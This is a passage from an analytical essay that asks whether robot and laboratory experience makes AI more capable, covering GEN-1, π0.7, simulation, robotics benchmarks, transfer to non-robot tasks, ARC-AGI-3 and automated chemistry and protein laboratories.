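| Servicing robot vacuums | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |
| Average | 19 | 64 | 99 |

Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task. It also reports long runs, including one in which a robot folded 200 boxes in a row without human intervention. A robot with a 99% success rate would fold 200 boxes without a failure about one time in seven. The true rate may have been higher, the run may have been lucky, or the robot may have recovered from some mistakes without help.

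The best evidence for pretraining is the comparison between the two versions of GEN-0, in which pretraining raised average success from 19% to 64%. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because, besides more data, Generalist used more computing power, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, growing the dataset from 270,000 to 500,000 hours would reduce prediction error by only about 6%. If the real exponent is near that, extra data alone probably can't explain the rise from 64% to 99%.

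GEN-1 also fits poorly with the view that AI needs robots, because Generalist says it pretrained both models without robot data. The data came from people who wore recording devices while they worked. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes these "data hands" as pincers that capture small movements and visual information. The earlier announcement was less clear, since it referred to a network of data collection devices "and robots". If the later account is right, GEN-1 had to learn during its final training both how to control the robot and how to do the task.

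The devices cost less than robots and may also produce better recordings. A person wearing pincers can feel an object resist. Generalist notes that remote operators usually lack this feedback, and that delays and a poor view also slow them down. Its recordings therefore include faster and more fluid movements than a robot under remote control would normally make.

All of this is physical data, but it comes from people. They pushed, felt the result and corrected themselves, and the model learned from recordings of them. GEN-1 is evidence that recordings of physical work help with physical work, but much weaker evidence that a machine has to gather most of its experience through its own body. The hour on the robot may still be essential, and Generalist reports no success rates for GEN-1 without it.

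### The case for real robots

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes the best-known argument against relying on substitutes for real-world robot data, such as simulation, videos of people and recordings made with hand-held grippers. His essay *Sporks of AGI* compares these substitutes to a spork, which can be used as a spoon or a fork but is not very good as either.

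A developer who uses data from people has to decide how their movements correspond to the robot's. Only behaviour that works for both can carry over. For example, a person folding a box may slide a thumbnail under a flap, which a robot with two thick fingers can't copy. The robot may also have useful movements that no person would demonstrate.

Levine expects this overlap to shrink as models improve. A stronger model can better distinguish a simulated box from a real one, so it can learn one behaviour for the simulator and another for the robot. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but that also hides information it could have used. He therefore sees substitute data as a supplement to experience on real robots. He told the podcast Automated that he ultimately wants robots to work and collect data in many settings.

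In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Levine responded to the objection that pilots learn a great deal in simulators. He said a pilot knows the aim is to fly a real aircraft full of passengers, and so pays attention to what will matter there. In his view, a model trained on simulated and real data has no such aim and learns them as two separate tasks. Levine compared the model to someone who gets very good at a flying game and then has to fly a real plane.

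He also argued that a system can't learn anything new about the world from experience it generates itself. It can rehearse a movement or compare two plans, but the information in the simulation has to come from another source. He said language models use synthetic data well because they have already learned from a lot of real data. He expects simulation to become more useful for robot models, too, once they have learned from real-world data.

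In the comments on Levine's site, one reader of the essay objected that practice on the real thing is obviously the best training, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. Tennis players can develop most of their skill through drills and then adjust to strong opponents. GEN-1 fits that pattern quite well, with half a million hours of preparatory training and one hour of practice on the real thing. Another reader argued that for a robot with human-like hands, recordings of people may be closer to the movements it has to learn than recordings of a robot with a simple gripper.

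There is already some evidence against the prediction that the overlap will shrink. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot models become able to learn tasks from videos of people as they are scaled up. As the pretraining data became more varied, the models represented human and robot movements in increasingly similar ways. This pretraining included data from robots, however, which fits Levine's view that real robot data make the substitutes useful.

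GEN-1 is a greater problem for his argument because its pretraining included no robot data. But pincers limit the wearer to movements that a robot gripper might also make, so the recordings may be unusually easy to transfer to robots. Success with these recordings doesn't show that ordinary videos of bare hands would work as well. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the answer, since Generalist has invested heavily in wearable devices and Physical Intelligence in data from robots. A fair test would spend the same amount on each kind of recording, train the same model on each, and compare the results on tasks that neither company chose.

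### Learning from video and games

Ordinary video is far more plentiful than recordings from robots or wearable devices. A model trained on it can learn how a flap moves when someone pushes it, but the video doesn't show which motor commands would make a robot's arm push the flap. To address this, NVIDIA built DreamZero by taking a model that generates video and training it to produce robot movements along with the predicted images. In principle, the model learns how scenes change from video and needs robot data only to connect that knowledge to the robot's movements.

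In Physical Intelligence's general-purpose model *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), an image model draws what the robot's cameras should see shortly afterwards, and a separate vision-language-action model (VLA) works out the movements needed to get there. The image model had learned from pictures and video on the web before the team trained it on robot recordings and videos of people.

In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, but the team had collected demonstrations only of the opposite task. Robots trained on such data often repeat what they have seen, whatever the instruction. Ai and colleagues found that the generated images were critical for success. Knowledge from outside robotics helped the robot do something its demonstrations did not show, although it still relied on robot data to turn the images into movements.

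Video games are another source of data, and the company General Intuition trains models on recordings of people playing them. Unlike most video, these recordings can include the player's actions as well as what happened next, and they contain a lot of movement through three-dimensional spaces. But a game's programmers decide what happens when a player pushes a box, and button presses contain no information about how hard to grip it. Game data therefore seem more promising for navigation than for handling objects.

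### Why walking is easier to simulate than folding

Simulation has worked much better for some physical skills, such as walking, than for others, such as folding a T-shirt. To simulate a walking robot, a program has to track a few dozen numbers, mainly the positions and speeds of the robot's joints. The parts are rigid, and their weights and lengths are known. Most of the uncertainty is about the motors and the contact between the feet and the ground.

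Developers can deal with that uncertainty by training thousands of virtual robots at once, some on slippery floors and others with heavier bodies or slower motors. A controller that can keep all of them upright has a good chance of working on a real robot, whose properties probably lie within the simulated range. Falls are also easy to detect, so the simulator can score each attempt automatically.

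A T-shirt has no fixed shape. A simulator that represents it as a grid of 50 by 50 points has to track 2,500 points, or 7,500 coordinates, and work out where the cloth touches itself. Friction between two layers can determine whether one slides over the other or drags it along. A small mistake at that moment produces a different fold, and every later movement starts from the wrong shape. Cardboard has a similar problem, because a crease becomes easier to bend after the first fold.

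Randomizing the friction and stiffness helps only if the simulator gets the basic behaviour right. If it can't reproduce how a sleeve catches under the shirt, varying those properties won't teach the robot to free the sleeve. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, says simulated physics falls short particularly with flexible objects and rapidly changing contacts. It considers simulation most successful for pretraining a base model, which developers then refine with data that closely match the robot and the task.

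### Practice as pretraining data

The main argument against relying mostly on pretraining is that even a very large set of human demonstrations contains few of a robot's own mistakes. Some researchers would therefore have robots learn more from practice. Levine agrees that practice is important but told Patel that it takes far too long unless the robot already knows something about the task. He pointed out that children take a very long time to learn basic skills such as writing.

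π0.7 makes the choice less stark, because its pretraining data include earlier models' attempts at tasks. Some of those attempts came from the espresso, laundry and box specialists trained with Recap. Using this data, the general model matched the specialists' performance and worked faster than they did on varied laundry and boxes. When Ai and colleagues left out all the autonomous attempts, the model did worse on every one of these tasks, especially in the number it completed per hour.

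Many of the attempts were slow or clumsy, and copying them all equally would teach the robot bad habits. The team therefore labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot works, it receives the labels for high speed, the highest quality and no mistakes. These labels resemble the "advantage" labels in Recap, but they also let the model learn from human demonstrations of uneven quality.

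In an experiment with T-shirts, Ai and colleagues trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their human demonstrations, with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the team added worse demonstrations, but without labels, the added demonstrations could make the robot perform worse. The value of more data therefore depends partly on whether the model can distinguish good demonstrations from bad ones.

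### Unfamiliar kitchens, robots and tasks

If broad pretraining gives robots general skills, they should be able to work in places they have never seen. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow sequences of three to six instructions for tasks such as tidying objects or wiping up spills. It followed a much larger share of the instructions than the company's two previous models.

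It also transferred a skill to an unfamiliar robot. The team had collected its T-shirt-folding demonstrations mostly on small, light arms and none on a pair of larger, heavier industrial arms, but the industrial arms folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. They gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller robot had usually tilted the gripper, so the model did more than replay the original movements.

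For comparison, ten experienced operators tried to fold shirts by controlling the same industrial arms, which none of them had used for that task. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. On average, they completed 90.9% of the task, slightly more than the model's 85.6%. The operators averaged 375 hours of experience with remotely controlled robots, so this was a demanding comparison. But it measured only their first attempts, and they would probably have improved with practice.

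π0.7 managed some short tasks for which the team had deliberately collected no robot data, including scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones. Longer tasks were harder. The Decoder reports that the model failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer on its own but succeeded when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. Ai and colleagues then used such instructions to train a second model to coach the robot. On five tasks the robot did about as well with this automatic coach as with a human one, and nobody had to record any new movements.

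Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) describes the model's results as the first signs of compositional generalization, the ability to solve new problems by recombining known skills. According to BusinessGhana, Levine says that once a model can do this, its capabilities grow "more than linearly" with the amount of data. This is compatible with the diminishing returns in GEN-0, because capabilities and prediction error are different quantities. A robot that can combine 10 actions with 10 kinds of object can do 100 tasks, and one that can combine 20 with 20 can do 400. The number of tasks could therefore grow quickly while prediction error falls slowly.

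The experiments are more direct evidence for the importance of variety than for that rate of growth. Ai and colleagues trained one model without the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on new short tasks.

Ai and colleagues report that success rates often exceed 90% on familiar tasks but fall to between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They also acknowledge that they can't be certain which tasks are new, because their dataset is so large that it may contain a similar movement under another label or as part of another task. When they searched it for robots using air fryers, they found two relevant episodes. The practical benefit is the same whether the robot is inventing a skill or adapting one it has seen, but the difference affects how far the result is likely to generalize.

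### What outside tests add

The companies that built GEN-1 and π0.7 also chose the test tasks and counted the successes. Independent comparisons are harder to arrange for robots than for chatbots, because someone has to set up the robot and reset the scene after every attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that robotics has many benchmarks but few up-to-date rankings, which makes it very hard to tell which models are better.

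*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this by sharing the work among evaluators at seven universities, who compare general-purpose models on the same type of robot. Each evaluator runs two models under the same conditions and judges which did better, so tasks and rooms can differ between evaluators. The first round covered seven models and more than 600 comparisons. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) reports a total of 3,883 sessions and 10,783 attempts as of July 2026.

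This design makes it hard for a developer to train for the test, because nobody fixes the tasks in advance. But the test is not completely independent of the companies, since three of the researchers behind it, including Levine, also worked on π0.7. The ranking also shows only which models do better than others. On a standard Elo scale, used to rank chess players, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its comparisons. It could do so even while failing at the tasks, as long as its rivals did worse.

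A robot model described as general-purpose can fail at most of the tasks set by someone other than its developer. In NVIDIA's RoboLab, a set of tests in simulation, π0, the general model that Physical Intelligence released in October 2024, succeeded in 27 of 420 attempts on one group of tasks and 1 of 220 on another. It ranked 20th. Cosmos3-Edge-Policy, in 17th place, succeeded 112 and 33 times on the same two groups. Both models are near the bottom of the list, so their scores don't represent the best that robots can do.

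NVIDIA reports that models rank in much the same order in RoboLab as in RoboArena. A simulator may therefore be good enough to compare models even if it is not accurate enough to teach them everything they need. Its success rates could still be wrong, though, because it could make every task too easy or too hard without changing the ranking.

Outsiders may soon be able to test newer models. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began a trial service, with a waiting list, that lets customers train its latest models further and run them on their own robots. The most useful tests would report success both before and after this further training. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether a high score in an unfamiliar kitchen came from the model's general skills or from the customer's recordings of that kitchen.

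## Does learning to act make a model better at anything else?

GEN-1 and π0.7 show that robots are getting better at robot work. The wider claim, that physical experience leads to more capable AI in general, also requires that the experience improve something that involves no robot, such as a proof, a diagnosis or a computer program. Companies often give no evidence of this. Google DeepMind (2026) calls its model Gemini Robotics 2 an important milestone on the way to "AGI in the physical world". The abilities Rogers describes in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* are fetching snacks, changing light bulbs and tying knots. These are impressive for a robot, but they don't show that the model reasons better about anything else.

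### Three directions of transfer

Knowledge can pass from the web to robots, from one robot task to another, and from robots to tasks without robots. Only the last kind of transfer supports the claim that robotics is a route to more capable AI, but most published evidence is about what robots gain.

A robot can pick up a toy dinosaur it has never handled because its model was trained on pictures and text from the web that included dinosaurs. Videos of people can also help a model that has been trained on varied robot data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), adding such videos nearly doubled the model's performance in situations that only the videos had covered.

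Google DeepMind hopes to transfer skills from one job or robot body to another, as π0.7 did when it folded shirts with unfamiliar industrial arms. Kanishka Rao, an engineer at the company, told Rogers that a robot has to understand its own body to do a backflip, but has to understand the world to cook eggs. If he is right, handling objects is more likely than acrobatics to teach a model something generally useful.

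Transfer out of robotics would mean, for example, that a model trained on millions of pushes and grasps got better at answering written questions about whether a stack of crates will topple. Improvement on contract law questions would be stronger evidence that learning to act makes a model more capable in general, because contract law is further from anything a robot does.

### What PaLM-E and RT-2 transferred

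Google researchers published two early and influential experiments in 2023. The first, PaLM-E, joined the language model PaLM to a network that processes images. *ABot-ER* (2026) explains that PaLM-E puts sensor readings directly into the sequence of tokens the language model reads. Given a picture and an instruction, PaLM-E wrote a plan, and separate programs moved the robot.

Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) trained *PaLM-E* on a mixture that was about 9% robot data and mostly images and text from the web. On simulated robot planning tasks with only 320 examples each, the model did much better when it had also learned from the rest of the mixture.

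Training that included robot data did not improve PaLM-E's language ability. Driess and colleagues compared each version of the model with the PaLM model it was built on, using text-generation tests. The smallest version, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87.3% of its performance, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost 3.9%. Robot data may not be the main cause, since over 90% of the training mixture came from other sources. The result suggests that a large enough model can undergo this kind of training while losing little of its language ability.

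RT-2, published four months later, also produced the robot's movements. It wrote each one as a short string of whole numbers giving the change in the gripper's position and angle and how far to open it. The model could therefore learn movements the same way it learned words, and it trained on web data and robot recordings together. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) report in *RT-2* that it succeeded in 62% of attempts in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for RT-1, an earlier robot model not built on a vision-language model. Asked for the extinct animal, it could pick a toy dinosaur out of a group of objects. It learned no new movements from the web data, but it used the movements in its robot data for new purposes. The experiments measured how web knowledge affected the robot's performance, so they provide little evidence about whether learning to act made the model better at anything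 else.

### How learning movements can erase knowledge

A neural network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so some of the weights that help it answer a history question also help it predict where a gripper should go. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current examples. If those examples are all recordings of robot arms, training won't correct a change that makes the history answer worse. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes the risk that a VLA fits the robot recordings too closely and overwrites the general knowledge it gained in pretraining.

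Many VLAs have an additional problem. Their developers attach a new module to a vision-language model to turn its internal calculations into smooth movements. The module starts with random weights, so at first its errors are a poor guide to what the rest of the model should change. Let *θ* be the weights of the vision-language model, *h*(*θ*) the numbers it passes to the new module, and *φ* the module's own weights. Training minimizes the sum of two errors:

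*L*_tokens(*θ*) + *L*_move(*φ*, *h*(*θ*))

The first is the error in predicting tokens, and the second is the error in the movements. The training procedure changes *θ* according to the gradient of this sum, which shows how the total error responds to a small change in each weight:

∂*L*_tokens/∂*θ* + (∂*L*_move/∂*h*) × (∂*h*/∂*θ*)

The second term carries the module's errors back into the vision-language model. Physical Intelligence's method, knowledge insulation, sets this term to zero. The module still takes *h* as input and is trained on its own errors, but those errors no longer change *θ*.

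The vision-language model still learns from robot data under this method. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues also train it to predict movements as compressed tokens, much as it predicts words, and to answer ordinary questions about images. Both kinds of prediction count towards *L*_tokens. They report that the resulting model learned quickly and followed instructions better than one in which the module's errors flowed back into the vision-language model.

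Other developers protect the model's existing knowledge in different ways, most commonly by continuing to mix data from outside robotics into the training. *Actions as Language* rewrites robot movements as descriptions in plain language, so that the new data resemble the model's earlier training data. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) combines image features from the original model with features adapted to the robot.

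All of these methods are meant to preserve what a model already knew, mainly so that the robot can use it. A robot model that matches its base model on general tests has met that goal, but it would have to score higher than its base to support the claim that learning to act makes a model better at other things.

### Three models and their base models

Three papers from 2026 report this kind of comparison: *Embodied-R1.5* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues), *GEM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues) and *Scaling Embodied Spatial Intelligence through Knowledge Recirculation* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues). Each team trained an open Qwen model with 8 or 9 billion parameters on embodied tasks. Ruan and colleagues call their system Anvil. The table gives average scores, with the number of tests in brackets.

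| Model and its base | Kind of test | Base | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied-R1.5, from Qwen3-VL-8B | Planning and correcting errors (4) | 54.2 | 65.3 |
| | Pointing to objects and places (9) | 59.2 | 72.8 |
| | Spatial questions (8) | 67.0 | 70.2 |
| | General questions about images (7) | 78.6 | 78.3 |
| GEM, from Qwen3-VL-8B | Locating and placing objects (3) | 54.9 | 58.8 |
| | Spatial questions (4) | 62.1 | 68.0 |
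| Anvil, from Qwen3.5-9B | Pointing and placing (3) | 50.7 | 69.2 |
| | Spatial and embodied questions (4) | 75.7 | 78.1 |

The largest gains were on the tests most like the training. Embodied-R1.5 gained an average of 3.2 points across eight tests of spatial questions, but nearly three quarters of that came from two of them, SAT and a test of relative depth. Its training data included a SAT dataset and depth-estimation exercises. On the other six tests the average gain was 1.2 points, and scores fell slightly on two. More than half of Anvil's total gain came from one pointing test, where its score rose from 42.3 to 80.7. On ERQA, a set of questions about reasoning for robots, Anvil gained only 0.7 points.

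Of the three models in the table, only Embodied-R1.5 has general scores, and on average these barely changed. It gained 2.8 points on MMMU, which has university-level questions with pictures, and lost 2.4 on AI2D, which has questions about diagrams. Yuan and colleagues accurately describe this as retaining general ability. To prevent forgetting, they had mixed in general training material on images, logic and following instructions, so the gain on MMMU may come from that material rather than from the robot training. All seven general tests use questions about images, and none covers programming or writing.

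Ruan and colleagues report that, in a separate experiment on one part of the Anvil method, a model kept 99.83% of its general ability to answer questions about images. This figure doesn't describe the final model.

Small differences in these scores mean little, because how a team runs a test can affect the score more than the training does. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.1 on VSI-Bench in tests by Yuan and colleagues and 57.9 in tests by Zhao and colleagues. On Where2Place, which asks a model to point to a suitable free space, the same two teams reported 64.0 and 61.3, but Ruan and colleagues reported 34.3. Anvil scored 68.0 on that test and its base model 48.0, but part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format.

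### Robot actions or spatial questions?

None of the gains in the table came from learning motor commands, because at this stage all three models gave written answers, sometimes as coordinates. Some of the training data did come from robots. Yuan and colleagues took recordings of a moving gripper, projected its path onto the camera image and trained the model to predict the path as a list of points. The model could learn from this where a gripper should go, but not how hard to press or what to do after a failed attempt. Crude simulations also worked well, which Yuan and colleagues think is because the shape and direction of a path matter more than realistic images.

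GEM separates two sources of improvement. Its base model scored 57.9 on VSI-Bench, and training on the team's questions and answers raised that to 68.6. When the model also had to learn to produce depth maps, which give the distance to each point in an image, it reached 70.6. The questions and answers therefore accounted for 10.7 of the 12.7 points gained. The depth maps added the other 2, but another AI model had generated some of them, so even this gain did not depend entirely on new physical measurements.

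Both teams then added motor commands and tested their models on robot tasks. With an action module, Embodied-R1.5 succeeded in 97.3% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, without large-scale pretraining on movements. Yuan and colleagues report 96.9% for π0.5 with such pretraining and 93.6% without it. GEM with an action module reached 96.1%, compared with 94.9% for a version that had not learned to produce depth maps. These results suggest that training on spatial questions transfers to robotics and can replace some robot data. The general scores for Embodied-R1.5 come from the version without the action module, so they don't show how motor training affects general ability.

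One of Ruan and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing reasoning about consequences. They took 506 sequences of household actions from a simulator, shuffled each to make a version that would not work, and asked models to judge whether each plan was valid, given the goal, the starting state and the rules for each action. A specialist model trained on action tasks scored 6.7 points higher than its base model. It rejected 90% of the invalid plans but accepted only 56% of the valid ones. Even here, the specialist learned from written rules and recorded plans, without carrying out any actions.

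### Google's embodied-reasoning models

Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models (ER for "embodied reasoning") are versions of its general-purpose Gemini model that observe and plan for a robot. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 averaged 62.8 on 15 embodied-reasoning tests, compared with 60.6 for GPT-5 and 59.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yuan and colleagues, using their own procedure and a partly different set of tests, found a narrower advantage. ER 1.5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 20 points at pointing but trailed it by 8 on spatial questions and 5 on planning.

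Its successor, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, has a similar profile. Google DeepMind says it beats the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash at pointing, counting and recognizing when a task has succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 gives robots a sharper brain for planning*.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) states that ER 2, released in July 2026, is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, with additional datasets for embodied reasoning. ER 2 produces text, and a separate VLA produces the movements. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that ER 2 correctly identified which fifth of a task a video frame came from 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They attribute its improvement on spatial questions to Gemini's general progress with images and other media, so in this case the general model improved the robot model.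 Neither publication compares ER 2 with Gemini 3.5 Flash on general tests such as mathematics or coding.

A similar pattern appeared in November 2026, when *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google's newest VLA. According to IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, a Chinese news report, the general model Gemini 4 Argon sped up the VLA's development by turning real camera scenes into thousands of simulated practice episodes and helping researchers work out why attempts had failed. Argon also resisted 99.5% of attempts to trick it into dangerous robot behaviour, compared with 82% for ER 2. If Argon's training included robot data, that data might partly explain these results, but the report doesn't mention any.

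### Progress without a body

During 2026, general models improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3, which tests a skill that having a body is supposed to teach. The test, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts players in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so they have to act to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5% (the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard software for running the test, which is the fair comparison with the earlier scores. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the information a model keeps in view, so better record-keeping raised its score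 by 37 points without any physical experience.

These results show that a system can learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment from the consequences of its actions without having a body. They are also strong evidence that models without bodies are still improving at interactive tasks. The developers don't publish complete lists of their training data, which may include some robot recordings, but these are general models that don't operate through a robot body.

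Actions in ARC-AGI-3 have exact results, and nothing in it has weight, friction or a hidden side that might be wet. A model could master it and still misjudge how a cardboard box will buckle. The scores also do not show whether Astra would have done better, or learned more efficiently, with physical experience as well. Astra's results are compatible with the more moderate claim that physical feedback would help but is not necessary.

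Developers have to divide their budgets between robot data and training on software tasks, and there is currently much better evidence that the software tasks make a general model more capable. Comparing Astra's rise directly with the flat general scores of Embodied-R1.5 would be unfair, though, because the largest AI companies have far more computing power than a team adapting a model with 8 billion parameters.

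### The missing experiment

A direct test of the wider claim would start with identical copies of a partly trained model and give each the same amount of computation and the same volume of additional data. The copies would differ only in the kind of data:

1. robot recordings with the motor commands and sensor readings
2. the same recordings as plain video, made up to the same volume with more video
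3. spatial questions and answers made from the recordings
4. ordinary text, code and video

The researchers would then test all the copies of the model on tasks that involve no robot, such as mathematics, programming and written questions about physical cause. The motor commands would have helped only if the copy trained with them did better than the copy trained on plain video. Another copy should learn from its own attempts with a robot instead of from recordings.

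The experiment would have to cover several model sizes, since PaLM-E's losses almost disappeared in the largest version. It would also need large tests and repeated training runs. Two equally good models that each answer about half of 1,000 questions correctly can easily differ by 4 percentage points through chance, though by less if they tend to miss the same questions. The amount of robot data matters too, because a small addition might have no measurable effect even if a large one would. Embodied-R1.5 learned from about 15 billion tokens of embodied data, whereas large general models learn from trillions of tokens.

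Some published studies contain parts of this design. Ruan and colleagues compared models trained with the same number of updates and examples. Adding spatial examples to a general mixture raised the Where2Place score by 30 points, averaged over two runs. But they did not match the number of distinct images or tokens, and the added examples were spatial questions, not robot movements. Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of depth maps but measured it on spatial and robot tests. Driess and colleagues measured language ability before and after training PaLM-E, which is closer to the right outcome, but they did not train a matching copy without robot data.

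A developer could largely answer whether learning to act improves a model's other abilities by combining Anvil's matched training with PaLM-E's language tests, and replacing the spatial questions with motor commands. Google is well placed to do this because it already trains general models and robot models in the same family.

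## What do physical experiments add, and how slow are they?

Silver and Sutton argue that AI needs experiments to get beyond existing knowledge. Their argument doesn't depend on whether learning to move a robot makes a model better at anything else, which nobody has yet shown. Some facts are in no dataset because nobody has measured them. For example, a model can't look up how much protein an untried mixture of 20 chemicals will produce, but it could find out by running an experiment.

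*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a laboratory system as embodied if it senses or acts on a specimen through any physical interface, such as a microscope or a set of fluid channels. Folding cardboard and heating powders both provide physical feedback, but folding mainly builds a skill, while heating an untried mixture produces a fact that other people and programs can use.

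### Facts that nobody has recorded

Chemistry has many such gaps. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), the literature gives an incomplete account of the critical factors in making inorganic materials, and chemists may not know some of them at all. Researchers also rarely publish failed experiments, so a model trained on papers learns mostly from successes.

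Simulation can supply only some of the missing information. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests how well language models can find new electrically insulating materials that conduct heat well, for use in computer chips. The best of seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four candidates per run that passed the computational checks. Of the candidates from all seven models, the company lists only one with a plausible way to make it.

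An experimental result can reach an AI in several ways. Developers can train the model on it, which changes the weights so that the model can use the lesson in all its later work. They can also put the result in the model's context, the information the model receives for a particular task, which leaves the weights unchanged. Or people may only record it, and a later model might read it. Experiments most plausibly make AI more capable in general when their results are used to change the weights, because a lesson from one experiment could then improve work on other problems. But any developer can train on a published result without owning a laboratory.

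### One cycle of an automated laboratory

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders by heating simpler powders together. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how it worked through a list of 57 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. Each cycle had four stages:

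1. **Propose.** A model trained on published recipes looked for known materials similar to the target and suggested up to five sets of starting powders. A second model chose the temperature.
2. **Make.** Machines weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol for nine minutes and dried the mixture. A robot arm loaded up to eight samples into each of four furnaces, which held them at the chosen temperature for four hours.
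3. **Measure.** After the samples had cooled, another arm ground each one up and put it in an X-ray machine for eight minutes. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged. Neural networks used the pattern to estimate how much of the sample was the target.
4. **Update.** If the target made up more than half of the sample, the attempt counted as a success. Otherwise, an algorithm worked out which pairs of substances had reacted along the way, stored those reactions in a database, and proposed new starting powders that should avoid the unhelpful ones.

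The search for a calcium iron phosphate shows how the last stage could help. The first recipes produced two intermediate substances that had little tendency to react further. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that provided almost ten times as much energy to drive the final reaction, and the yield rose by about 70%.

The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. The chemistry determined much of this pace. The furnaces took more than two hours to reach 300°C, because some phosphate ingredients might have evaporated before reacting if heated faster.

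By the team's corrected count, the laboratory made 36 of the 57 targets. Thirty of those came from recipes that the models had derived from the literature, which is itself a record of other people's experiments. Only six depended on the laboratory's own feedback. Szymanski and colleagues traced three of the failures to probable errors in the calculations that had predicted the targets would be stable.

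The A-Lab stored the 88 reactions it observed in a database instead of using them to update the weights of its neural networks. The database could rule out up to 80% of the possible recipes for a target, but it could help only with choosing powders and temperatures.

### Were the materials new?

The original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* claimed 41 "novel" compounds from 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined these and two more that the laboratory's team had made with human help. They concluded that none of the 43 was new.

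Leeman and colleagues objected that automated analysis of X-ray patterns is not yet reliable. In many cases, known compounds explained the pattern better than the target did. Their other objection was that the calculations assign each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random, which is called disorder. A predicted compound can therefore look new when chemists already know the disordered version. Leeman and colleagues thought this was likely for two thirds of the claimed successes.

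In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, the A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) write that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, upheld 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper treats a partially disordered version of a target as a success, so part of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as making the target.

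The A-Lab's robots could run all night, and the lab could measure a sample in eight minutes. But people had to recheck the X-ray patterns, and it took more than two years to correct the public account of what the measurements showed. Xu and colleagues distinguish between carrying out the intended experiment, using the result to choose the next one, and having a record that supports a scientific claim. The A-Lab was much stronger on the first two than on the third.

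### GPT-5 and 36,000 protein recipes

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston to lower the cost of making protein without living cells. The method mixes an extract from broken-up bacteria with salts, sugars, other ingredients and DNA that carries the instructions for the protein.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 tiny wells, software checked that the laboratory could carry them out, and robots filled the wells. The mixtures usually sat for 20 hours. The test protein glows, so a machine could measure how much each well had produced. Each plate normally held 78 recipes, each in four wells.

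| Round | Plates | Recipes | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had only its existing knowledge |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff added ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Staff improved the DNA and extract; GPT-5 got the internet, data tools and a paper on the best earlier recipe |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Similar approach to round 3 |
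| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | People's criteria determined which GPT-5 designs to run |

The recipes in the table add up to 28,008, but the paper gives a total of 29,527 for these rounds. The laboratory tested 36,000 recipes across the whole project.

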